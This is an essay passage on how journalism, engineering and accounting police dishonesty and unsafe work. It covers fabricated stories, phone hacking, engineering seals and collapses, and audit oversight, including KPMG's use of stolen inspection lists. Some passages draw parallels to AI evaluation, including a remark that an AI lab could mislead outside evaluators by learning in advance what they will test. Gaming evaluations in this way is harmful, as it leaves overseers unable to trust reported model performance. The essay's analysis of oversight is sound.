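In September 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", Janet Cooke's account of an eight-year-old heroin addict. City officials searched for the boy and could not find him, and some of Cooke's colleagues doubted the story, but her editors stood by her. The story won a Pulitzer Prize in April 1981. Journalists at the *Toledo Blade*, where she had once worked, then noticed that the biography released with the prize did not match what they knew of her. The *Post*'s editors questioned her, and she admitted that Jimmy did not exist. She resigned, and fifteen years later she was working in a department store in Michigan. The *Post* returned the prize, and its ombudsman published a long account of what had gone wrong.

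In May 1998 Stephen Glass wrote an article in *The New Republic*, a political magazine, about a teenage hacker who had extorted money and a job from a software company called Jukt Micronics. Adam Penenberg, a reporter for Forbes's online magazine, tried to follow up the story and found no trace of the company. Glass had made a fake website for it and had his brother pose as one of its executives on the phone. Glass's editor dismissed him, and the magazine concluded that he had invented all or part of 27 of his 41 articles.

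Glass then tried to become a lawyer, but in January 2014, nearly sixteen years after his dismissal, the California Supreme Court unanimously refused to admit him to the bar. The judges found that he had not proved he had reformed, partly because his application to the New York bar had overstated how much he helped identify the fabrications. Journalists have no licence that can be revoked, but the public record of what Glass did as a journalist helped keep him out of law, which requires one.

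Jayson Blair resigned from the *New York Times* in May 2003. Robert Rivard, editor of the *San Antonio Express-News*, had complained that Blair's story about a missing soldier's family copied from Macarena Hernandez, a reporter at Rivard's paper.

Ten days later, in a front-page account of more than 7,000 words, the *Times* reported problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since the previous October. The paper's two most senior editors resigned within weeks.

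### Why the penalty sticks

Outsiders with no reason to protect their publications helped to expose Cooke, Glass and Blair. Salisbury's rivals in Chicago had gained by joining in his lie, because they too were paid by the column. By Cooke's time, a journalist could win credit by exposing a competitor's fake, much as outside researchers now do by exposing false AI scores.

Bylines also made inventing stories riskier for reporters, because an editor considering an applicant can look up what that person has published and what other papers have said about it. Employers can reject or dismiss someone without a tribunal. The rule against invention is also unusually clear, since whether a child described in an article exists is a question of fact, while people can argue endlessly about whether the article is slanted.

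People who appear in a story can complain about inventions in it, but they don't always do so. The family of Jessica Lynch, an American soldier captured in Iraq, noticed that Blair had described a view of tobacco fields and cattle from their porch that did not exist. They joked about it and did not call the paper. Warnings from inside a paper can also fail. A year before Blair resigned, one of his editors emailed colleagues that they had to stop him writing for the *Times*.

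Glass and Blair both published many false stories before anyone caught them, so the risk of being caught for any one story was probably small. If each fake had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, a reporter who wrote 27 of them would have about a 75 per cent chance of being caught, compared with 5 per cent for someone who did it once and stopped. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent habitual liars, and they cannot show how many reporters have invented a single quotation.

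### Phone hacking and the "rogue reporter"

Journalists at several British tabloids spent years listening to other people's voicemail, often by dialling in and entering a default PIN. In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator who worked for the paper. The editor, Andy Coulson, resigned but said he had not known about the hacking. For several years the publisher maintained that Goodman was a single "rogue" reporter.

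This single-culprit defence was already open to doubt. Mulcaire had also admitted hacking the phones of five people outside the royal household, including a politician and a football union official, who were of little obvious use to a royal editor. In a March 2007 letter to the company, Goodman said that other staff had hacked phones too, and that people had discussed it openly at editorial meetings until the editor banned any mention of it. The public did not see the letter until 2011.

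*The Guardian* reported in 2009 that the publisher had paid large sums to settle claims by other victims. The Press Complaints Commission, which the newspaper industry funded to police itself, found no evidence that phone hacking was continuing. It later withdrew its report. In July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Advertisers pulled out, and the publisher closed the paper within a week. A jury convicted Coulson of conspiracy to hack phones in 2014. In 2023 a High Court judge found that hacking had been extensive at Mirror Group Newspapers from 2006 to 2011 and had continued to some extent even during the public inquiry that followed the scandal.

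The checks that expose invented stories worked badly against hacking because the stories it produced were often true. A victim who read one might suspect a friend of talking to the press, and had no false statement to complain about. Rivals who used the same methods had little to gain from exposing them, and editors got scoops. Reporters who took pride in getting the story could feel they were meeting their occupation's standards while breaking the law.

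Blaming one person also has a long history in the press. In imperial Germany, the law required each newspaper issue to name someone legally responsible for its contents. Petra McGillen, in Dartmouth's *A 19th-Century History of Fake News*, describes how opposition papers hired janitors, office boys and injured veterans as "sitting editors", who sometimes went to jail for articles they could not read. Unlike them, Goodman was guilty, but in both cases punishing one person allowed the organisation to carry on as before.

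### Dishonest outlets that look honest

Tucher argues in an essay for Rorotoko that the success of journalism's rules also created a problem, because once honest reporting had a recognisable form, dishonest people could copy it. She calls it "fake journalism" when partisans and activists use the outward signs of professional reporting to make falsehoods believable. In the words of a Columbia News summary of her book, news "doesn't have to be true as long as it looks true".

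The threat of dismissal does little to deter such outlets, because the owner wants the false stories and the staff may not care what other journalists think of them. McGillen describes websites that publish bogus AI-generated stories and pay freelancers to put their names and faces on them. Tucher said in 2018 that respectable newspapers once had the moral authority to fight fakes, and doubted that any institution still had as much.

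Her argument does not show that the rule failed inside the newsrooms that adopted it. A paper that fires people for inventing stories is still more reliable than one that does not, although readers may find it harder to tell the two apart. Accusations of faking can also mislead readers. When the Black journalist Ida B. Wells exposed false stories in the southern press that portrayed Black men as sexual predators, white editors dismissed her accurate reports as "Ida Wells fakes".

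## How engineers came to answer personally for unsafe work

In many places, a developer cannot lawfully build a school, hotel or bridge until a licensed engineer has accepted responsibility for the design by name. This gives licensed engineers a stronger position than reporters, since a newspaper can dismiss a reporter who invents a story but does not need a reporter's permission to publish a story.

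### What a seal certifies

The engineer accepts that responsibility with a seal, which is a stamp or electronic mark showing the engineer's name and usually a licence number. According to the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*, sealing and signing a document means that the work is accurate to the best of the engineer's knowledge, complies with the relevant codes and follows normal standards of practice, to protect life, health and property. The seal does not guarantee that the structure will stand, because an engineer can do everything properly and the design can still fail for a reason nobody understood.

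*The Texas Engineering Practice Act*, as amended in 2019, allows officials who enforce engineering law to accept a plan only if it carries an engineer's seal. An engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can therefore hold up the project by refusing to seal it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body, says the sealing engineer's authority over public safety overrides even that of the engineer's own company.

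Texas applicants normally need a suitable degree, passes in the licensing exams and at least four years of practice. They must also supply references from three engineers who know their character, and list any licence that another board has refused, suspended or revoked. Each American state licenses engineers separately, so this disclosure helps a board take account of penalties imposed in other states.

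The Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures* let engineers seal only their own work, work they have directly supervised, and standard specifications they have reviewed and chosen. The code's *Sealing Misconduct* makes it misconduct to knowingly seal something that may endanger the public, to use a seal after losing the licence, or to give other people general access to an electronic seal. New York lets engineers seal other people's plans in some circumstances. They must first write a thorough evaluation, then keep it for at least six years, and they may have to answer for the plans as if they had drawn them.

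Newspapers in imperial Germany hired janitors to take the blame. A construction company cannot easily do the same, because the person who seals its plans must be qualified and have supervised or checked the work, and has a career to lose.

But a client can look for a more willing engineer. In the dispute behind *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an architect refused to seal a set of plans until the client paid another $17,000. The client instead hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed, changed and sealed them. The state board tried to discipline Bird, though nobody said his final plans were substandard. The architect refused over money, but a client could also try to replace an engineer who refused over safety. A refusal stops an unsafe project only if the next engineer shares the first one's standards or fears discipline by the same board.

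### A bridge, a ring and a school

On 29 August 1907, half of an unfinished railway bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec City collapsed and killed 75 workers. The designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight of the steel. Theodore Cooper, the eminent consulting engineer who oversaw the design from New York, later learned that the bridge would be heavier than planned and judged the extra stress acceptable.

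That August, engineers at the site saw that some of the main steel members were bending. One of them travelled to New York to tell Cooper, who telegraphed the steel company in Pennsylvania to add no more load. Work continued, and the bridge fell the same afternoon. A Canadian royal commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the steel company's designer, Peter Szlapka. In 1916 the centre span of the replacement bridge fell into the river as workers were raising it, and another 13 people died.

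Many Canadian engineers wear an Iron Ring on the little finger of their working hand. Early rings were ordinary wrought iron, and the body that runs the ring ceremony has denied the false but popular legend that the first ones came from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, proposed a ceremony for new engineers in 1922, and Rudyard Kipling wrote the text. At the first ceremony, in 1925, engineers promised not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. An engineer who breaks the promise can go on practising unless a provincial regulator steps in, because the ring is not a licence.

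American states began licensing engineers in 1907, starting with Wyoming. Texas followed after a gas explosion destroyed a school in New London on 18 March 1937. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, puts the deaths at almost 300 of the 500 students and 40 teachers in the building (*For Today's Responders, 1937 Texas Tragedy Still Carries Lessons for Avoiding Disaster*, 2015). According to *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an entry in the archival database SNAC, a faulty gas connection caused the explosion, and the public demanded that engineers be registered because it believed poor engineering was partly to blame. The legislature created a licensing board the same year.

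Licensing was probably not the best remedy. The gas had built up unnoticed because it had no smell, and Texas also began requiring gas companies to add one, which dealt with the danger more directly. The licence was also undemanding for decades. According to its own history, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors judged applicants on education and experience before 1992 and did not require an exam.

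### Putting the public before the client

A licence makes an engineer answerable for unsafe work, but it does not settle whose interests the engineer should serve. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's first professional obligation. An engineer who went over a manager's head about a danger could therefore appear to be violating the code.

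American codes reversed this order over the following decades. In 1974 the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of the main engineering societies, told engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted similar wording in 1976. NSPE had made the change earlier. *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, an account Stephen Unger first published in 1973, quotes the NSPE code's instruction that the engineer treat "his duty to the public welfare as paramount".

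An engineer who refuses an unsafe instruction can cite the clause when accused of disloyalty. But citing it does not protect the engineer's salary, and a voluntary society can do little to an employer that ignores the clause.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City while between 1,500 and 2,000 people were there. The Missouri Court of Appeals counted 114 dead and at least 186 injured in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). NIST (2011), the successor to the federal agency that investigated the collapse, gives 113 dead.

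One walkway crossed the lobby at the fourth floor, directly above another at the second. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both. Each walkway hung from the rods separately, so the upper walkway's connections had to support only that walkway.

The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The builders used this arrangement, according to the federal report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, by Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues. The change was as if two people were climbing down a rope and the lower one let go and held the upper one's ankles. The upper climber's grip, which had supported one person, would then have to support two.

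Federal investigators found that even in the original design, the connections had only 60 per cent of the capacity that the city's building code required. The change doubled the load on the upper connections, and as built they had 31 per cent of the required capacity.

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at G.C.E., approved the change. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Duncan later testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but his drawings made their design look finished, and Havens reasonably assumed it was. When a technician at G.C.E. asked about the strength of the rods and the switch to two sets, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound, without doing the necessary calculations.

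The firm then had another chance to find the mistake. Part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that they had examined the walkways and "found them to be satisfactory".

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found that Duncan and Gillum had been grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked both men's certificates and the firm's. An appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988, more than six years after the collapse.

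The commission's definition separates failures of skill from failures of duty, much as Bosk's surgeons did. Duncan lost his licence for vouching for a connection he had not checked, not for checking it carefully and getting the answer wrong. The court added that the engineers would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. But nobody outside the firm discovered the missing calculations in time. A third walkway in the same lobby stayed up, though it also had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building. The seal made it easy to establish who was responsible after the collapse, but it did little to make anyone more likely to catch the problem beforehand.

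Duncan and Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The court called evidence of custom irrelevant because state law gave the duty to the engineer. A written legal duty has a considerable advantage over an informal norm because it can bind engineers even when custom departs from it.

Gillum also said he could not answer for Havens's staff, over whom he had no authority. But under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of a project's plans was responsible for the whole engineering project, except for documents the engineer specifically disclaimed in writing. Gillum had disclaimed nothing, so unlike the publisher of the *News of the World*, he could not leave all the blame with one employee.

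The accused also had protections that colleagues seldom give someone they shun over a rumour. The commission had also found Gillum guilty of misconduct over the false report on the atrium. The court agreed that the evidence supported this finding but threw it out because the board had never charged him with that misconduct.

### Engineers whose seal nobody needs

The seal protects the public only where the law requires one, which is mostly for buildings and public works. Texas exempted the employees of private industry from licensing in 1965. According to the state board, industry pushed hardest for the exemption and regarded licensing as unnecessarily restrictive. The current exemption covers a company's staff when they research, design or make its products, as long as they do not offer engineering services to the public. The law specifically counts computer software and semiconductor devices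 as products, so any proposal to license AI engineers would have to deal with this exemption.

Other states have similar exemptions, and many engineers never seek a licence. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court put the number of graduate engineers in the country at more than 750,000, of whom about 325,000 were registered. The rest might have thought of themselves as professionals, but they had no licence for a board to revoke. They also could not stop a product by withholding a seal, as the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 found.

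Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new rail system around San Francisco, had already learned that a code could offer little protection. From 1969 Holger Hjortsvang wrote memos to his superiors about the automatic system that would control the trains. He predicted that in full operation it would stop a train about every three and a half hours. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, raised similar concerns and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, in another department, worried about how BART and its contractors were supervising the tests, and about opening dates he thought unrealistic.

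Late in 1971 the three went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, who took the matter to other directors and then to the press. In February 1972 the board voted ten to two to support the managers, who then tried to find out who had talked to Helix. In early March the managers told the three to resign or be fired, and dismissed them when they refused. BART gave no written reasons, but according to Friedlander, Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

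On 2 October 1972, three weeks after the first section opened, the control system failed and a train ran past the end of Fremont station, injuring several passengers. Several independent studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns.

Engineering societies tried to help the three engineers. The California Society of Professional Engineers investigated, concluded that they had acted in the public interest, and took its findings to the state senate. It considered going to court for them but never did. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief in their lawsuit against BART, asking the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract implicitly requires the engineer to protect public safety. Under that rule, an employer that fired an engineer for doing so would breach the contract.

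The court never ruled on the idea because the engineers, who had sued for $885,000, settled for a reported $75,000, as Unger recounts. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to their managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. In 1978 an IEEE society gave each of them a certificate and $750.

Blankenzee also said that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him by calling him a troublemaker. If he was right, the stigma fell on an engineer who had reported a danger. Employers controlled the jobs, and the societies that admired the three engineers could not offer them work.

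Software engineers could later become licensed too, but almost none did. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the American licensing exams, introduced one for software engineering. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board among the exam's developers. Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019.

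One obstacle IEEE-USA mentions is that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many competent software engineers lacked the background. The industrial exemption probably mattered more. A structural engineer needs a licence to sign off buildings, but a programmer at a software company could pass two difficult exams and gain no power or job that an unlicensed colleague lacked.

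### A safety rule that broke competition law

Even licensed engineers may lose work to rivals who charge less and do less checking. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tried to prevent this with a 1964 rule that barred members from giving clients any figure they could use to compare prices before choosing an engineer. Clients were supposed to choose on background and reputation, and only then negotiate a fee. If a client insisted on bids, members had to withdraw.

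The US government sued NSPE in 1972 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. ASCE removed its own restrictions on bidding after they were challenged, as its history of the dispute explains (ASCE, 2007), but NSPE fought the suit. It argued that careful design is expensive, so engineers who had to bid low would skimp on it and specify wasteful or dangerous structures.

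Figures in the case make the argument about waste plausible. Engineers' fees came to about 5 per cent of construction costs, but their decisions determined between 50 and 80 per cent of the cost of a typical facility. If a building costs $10 million, including a fee of $500,000, cutting the fee by a fifth saves the client $100,000. That saving disappears if hasty design raises the other costs by just over 1 per cent.

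In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck the rule down without deciding whether bidding led to unsafe work. The lower courts had made no finding on that question, and the justices held that none was necessary. Under what American courts call the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress had already settled whether competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act. The justices called NSPE's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They refused to make an exception for dangerous work because cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can also hurt people, and exempting them all would amount to repealing the law.

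The Hyatt case is slight evidence against NSPE's argument. The Missouri court noted that owners do not normally choose a building's design team by bidding, and that G.C.E. received a fixed fee of $247,500. Its engineers still failed to check the connections. Such failures can therefore happen without bidding, though one case cannot show whether bidding makes them more common.

Under the ruling, any client may still ignore price and choose the engineer it trusts most, and any engineer may decide independently not to quote a fee before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way NSPE wanted. NSPE broke the law because its members, who were competitors, agreed to impose that method on every client. The justices accepted that ethical rules may lawfully "regulate and promote" competition, and they left NSPE free to ask the trial court to allow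 a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether benefits other than promoting competition could ever count in a professional rule's favour, but he thought NSPE's rule was far too broad.

NSPE deleted the rule. In NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), two lawyers point out that the Supreme Court applied the decision again in 2021, in a case about limits on benefits for college athletes. The Court repeated that anyone who wants an exemption from the Sherman Act should ask Congress.

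Under this reasoning, a professional rule against faking test results should be fairly safe, because customers can compare products only if the reported results are honest. An agreement among rival companies to hold back their products until all had finished certain tests would be much riskier, since it would limit how soon they could compete. In an American court, the companies could not defend it just by showing that the delay made people safer. Employers could face similar trouble if they agreed never to hire someone who had faked a test, although each may decide on its own not to hire that person. A legislature can impose rules that competitors may not safely agree on in private. The seal restricts competition by shutting unlicensed people out of the work, but it does so under state law.

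## Why accountants lost the right to police themselves

Accountants have licences, entrance exams, a code of conduct and national bodies that write rules for their work. American law also guarantees them customers, because any company that sells shares to the public must hire an outside accountant to audit it, which means checking its accounts and giving an opinion on whether they are fair. In 1933, when Congress was considering this requirement, Senator Alben Barkley asked Colonel Arthur Carter, who spoke for the accountants, who audited the auditors. Carter answered, "Our conscience." The exchange appears in *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the inspectorate that Congress set up almost seventy years later.

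### Stock that did not exist

The balance sheet of McKesson and Robbins, a large American drug and liquor company, showed $44 million of inventory and nearly $26 million owed by customers at the end of 1937. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, later estimated that the balance sheet overstated assets by about $19 million, slightly more than half of it in inventory.

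The company's auditors, Price Waterhouse, had followed the custom of the time. Auditors rarely watched anyone count stock. They accepted management's written statement of how much there was, and argued that they were not qualified to identify or measure goods. On the four-step scale, leaving stock uncounted was tolerated.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, ordered hearings on 29 December 1938 (SEC 1940). A *Journal of Accountancy* editorial, reproduced in Henselmann and Hofmann's *Case 1*, compared the publicity to "a torrent of cold water". Some companies looked beyond accountants for reassurance. According to Time magazine, the distiller Schenley hired consulting engineers to confirm that its $44 million of inventory existed.

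Accountants were also criticizing themselves. In comments that the American Institute of Accountants gathered in January 1939, a member from Georgia asked why auditors spent so much time verifying perhaps $3 million in cash and sometimes almost none on $40 million of inventory. A member from Ohio wrote that independent auditing would be finished if the SEC began examining listed companies itself.

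The institute's council adopted new procedures on 9 May 1939, and a members' meeting approved a revised version on 19 September, less than nine months after the SEC ordered its hearings. *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (American Institute of Accountants, 1948) includes the final text. Wherever it was "practicable and reasonable", auditors had to attend the stock count and satisfy themselves that the company was counting properly. They also had to confirm customers' debts directly with the customers when those debts made up a significant share of the company's assets. Some auditors had already done both, but usually as extras arranged with the client.

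The institute conceded very little. In the same document, it maintained that existing methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions" and warned that the new steps would cost businesses money. It also doubted whether the profession could attend all the counts, because so many companies closed their books on 31 December, and it urged companies to choose other dates. In the May version, the institute had told auditors to disclose any omission of the new steps. In the September version, it dropped this requirement where the omission did not call for a formal exception, because readers took such notes as a hint that something was wrong.

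Even so, the new rule was clear enough for colleagues to enforce, because an auditor either had gone to the warehouse or had not. The profession changed quickly because, within a few months, it faced hostile headlines, competition from engineers and the prospect of government examiners.

### Self-regulation under commercial pressure

The government examiners did not come, and accountants went on supervising one another. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the system that the institute, by then the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up in 1977. Audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and a Public Oversight Board watched over the reviews. The board's members were supposed to represent the public, but some had close ties to the profession. Its last chairman had been a partner at the audit firm Arthur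 Andersen, and its vice chairman a partner at Price Waterhouse, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

The board had little power. Member firms paid for it and capped its budget at $5.2 million. Nobody in the system could force a witness to testify or a firm to hand over records. The harshest penalty was exclusion from membership or whatever else members had agreed in advance to accept. When an audit failed, a committee of volunteer accountants examined the firm's quality controls but did not decide whether anyone was to blame. The committee also could not keep its evidence confidential, which delayed its inquiries.

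Meanwhile, commercial pressure was changing the accounting firms. Zeff (2003), in *How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today*, traces how this pressure affected their professional character over about twenty years from the early 1980s. He includes the actions of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, among the defining events. Accountants, like engineers, had to give up rules that limited how members competed for clients.

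Members noticed the change early. In 1976 only two of the eight largest firms wrote to a Senate subcommittee on letterhead that identified them as accountants or auditors. In 1980 the AICPA's outgoing chairman, William Gregory, complained that some members had become "intensely commercial". In 1985 an AICPA committee reported that self-restraint was eroding at an unprecedented rate. Senior members of any occupation may think standards are slipping, so this testimony is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

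The number of companies that had to correct accounts already filed with the SEC rose from three in 1981 to 270 in 2001, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). Closer scrutiny could explain some of the rise, but auditors also had a clear incentive to approve doubtful figures. The company under audit paid them and could replace them, while the investors who might lose money later were strangers.

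### The review that Andersen passed

Enron, a Houston energy trader, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest American company ever to do so. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had certified accounts that the Senate committee's staff called apparently fraudulent. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review.

Deloitte & Touche, a larger rival, had carried out the review. It examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte knew about Enron and had added checks, and the Public Oversight Board had sent three or four of its own staff to watch. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists Deloitte's criticisms, which did not affect the overall verdict. They included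 how Andersen documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee an audit.

A reviewer could honestly approve a firm's general methods even if one team had badly mishandled one client, but the leniency seems to have gone further than that. According to CFO magazine's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, an unpublished SEC draft found that the five largest firms often discovered major flaws in one another's audits and then gave one another high marks in public. The draft lapsed after Harvey Pitt became SEC chairman. CNN (2002) noted that he had once been a lawyer for all five firms, but that there was no specific information that he had cancelled the draft.

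Competition helped expose Stephen Glass, because the reporter who caught him got a story out of it. An audit firm that gave a rival a failing review would have gained much less. It could expect a harsh review in return, and a scandal at one large firm might bring regulation for all of them.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who began her career at the firm, argued that staff had thrown away duplicates and old magazines before the SEC issued any subpoena. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Because prosecutors brought the case and it concerned shredding, Andersen's collapse is poor evidence that accountants disgrace colleagues for bad audits.

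The Public Oversight Board resolved in January 2002 to disband after the SEC proposed a replacement without consulting it, and it closed on 1 May. One supporter of the Sarbanes-Oxley bill told the Senate that self-regulation had "abused the confidence in the markets" (Congressional Record, 2002). President George W. Bush signed the bill on 30 July, creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

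### What outside inspection changed

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. It chooses which audits to examine, keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, and publishes part of its findings. Inspectors check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. If the auditors didn't, the inspectors record a deficiency, even if the company's accounts are correct.

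The effect of inspections is hard to measure in the United States because every American firm that audits public companies faces them, which leaves no comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors abroad instead. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, but some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. Before inspections began, auditors in the two groups of countries showed no observable difference. Afterwards, those open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls and warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

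The survival warnings are the weakest of these measures. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, which compares such measures with the PCAOB's own findings, Aobdia reports that audits with survival warnings were more likely to be deficient. Auditors may issue the warnings to protect themselves.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, used inspectors' reports on American audit firms to test whether firms with worse results then became stricter. They focused on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep errors out of its accounts. From 2010 the PCAOB had told its inspectors to look closely at how auditors tested these controls. The study adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

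Firms did become stricter. Going from a low deficiency rate (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th) raised the predicted chance that a client would later receive an adverse opinion on its controls from 2.0 to 5.2 per cent. Auditors were also more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts really were misstated, which suggests they were not just trying to please inspectors. Audit fees rose too, as expected if auditors were doing more work, but the rise was statistically significant only at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

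The journal version, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), reached the same conclusion but noted that earlier research had found little evidence that American audits had improved. It also reported auditors' objection that inspectors mostly penalize differences of professional judgement. Investors seem to have valued the inspections. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used differences in when inspections reached companies, and found that a company's share price responded more strongly to earnings surprises once its auditor had come under inspection.

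Inspections may work more by raising the chance of detection than by changing auditors' standards. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied firms' checks on their own teams. Teams put in extra effort for an inspection, but those that received a good rating then went back to their earlier level. If careful work had become part of how these auditors saw themselves, more of the extra effort should have lasted.

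### The stolen inspection lists

The PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, and the SEC's chief accountant was highly critical. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how senior staff tried to improve the firm's inspection results.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of the firm. Before leaving, he copied the PCAOB's confidential list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's audit quality group, told him to remember where his "paycheck came from". Sweet gave the list to Thomas Whittle, the partner who oversaw inspections. Whittle forwarded it to Middendorf and added, "We will not be broadcasting this." The list came too late for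 KPMG to change much, because the firm had already locked most of the working papers, where auditors record their evidence.

The next list arrived in time for KPMG to change its files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry at missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had followed Sweet to KPMG. He read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but the rules allowed auditors 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the papers for seven banks and suggested changes. David Britt, another partner, told the audit teams that the review was the routine end of a programme covering 35 banks.

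Inspectors had often criticized how KPMG checked the money that banks set aside for bad loans. In 2016 they did not, and they said two of the audits Sweet had reviewed were unusually good. Whittle began to worry that if KPMG could not get the next year's list, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

After discovering the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits and found that six were deficient in their checks on bad loans. The leaked list had let KPMG prepare for the inspections it expected, but these ten audits were not on it, so they showed the firm's real standard of work. An AI lab could mislead outside evaluators of its models in the same way if it learned beforehand what they would test.

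In February 2017 Wada supplied 47 more names. These audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more. Middendorf said the information was "too good not to use". Sweet warned some of the partners concerned, and one of them suspected from what he told her that KPMG had confidential information. Her suspicions reached management, and KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had altered the relevant papers. The firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on exams. Compliance Week reported that the SEC barred Holder, Britt and Whittle from practising before it as accountants.

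### Cheating on ethics exams

KPMG staff at every level, including partners in charge of audits, shared the answers to training exams. Others lowered an exam's pass mark by editing the web link to it, and some of them passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. Some of the exams covered training that the SEC had ordered in 2017 because KPMG had failed to audit an oil and gas company properly. Nobody reported the sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the firm investigated.

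Two days after the SEC's order against KPMG, the head of Ernst & Young (EY) in the United States warned her staff that EY would not tolerate sharing answers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), 91 of EY's audit staff asked for, used or shared answer keys after that message. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 EY staff sent or received the answers to ethics exams that accountants in most states must pass to get a licence. Hundreds more cheated on courses they needed to keep one. Many admitted knowing this was against the rules, but said they were busy or had failed repeatedly.

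EY had dealt with cheating before. From 2012 to 2015, more than 200 of its audit staff had used a software flaw that let them pass tests with as little as one correct answer. EY disciplined those involved and issued repeated warnings, but did nothing more to detect cheating.

The firm then misled its regulator. On the day of the warning, the SEC asked EY whether it had received any complaints about cheating. That same day, an employee reported that a colleague had emailed them answers to an ethics exam. EY's reply described five earlier matters and gave the impression that it had no current problem. Senior lawyers at EY knew about the new report by 21 June but never corrected the reply. The SEC learned the truth almost nine months later, from the PCAOB. EY paid $100 million, the SEC's largest penalty against an audit firm.

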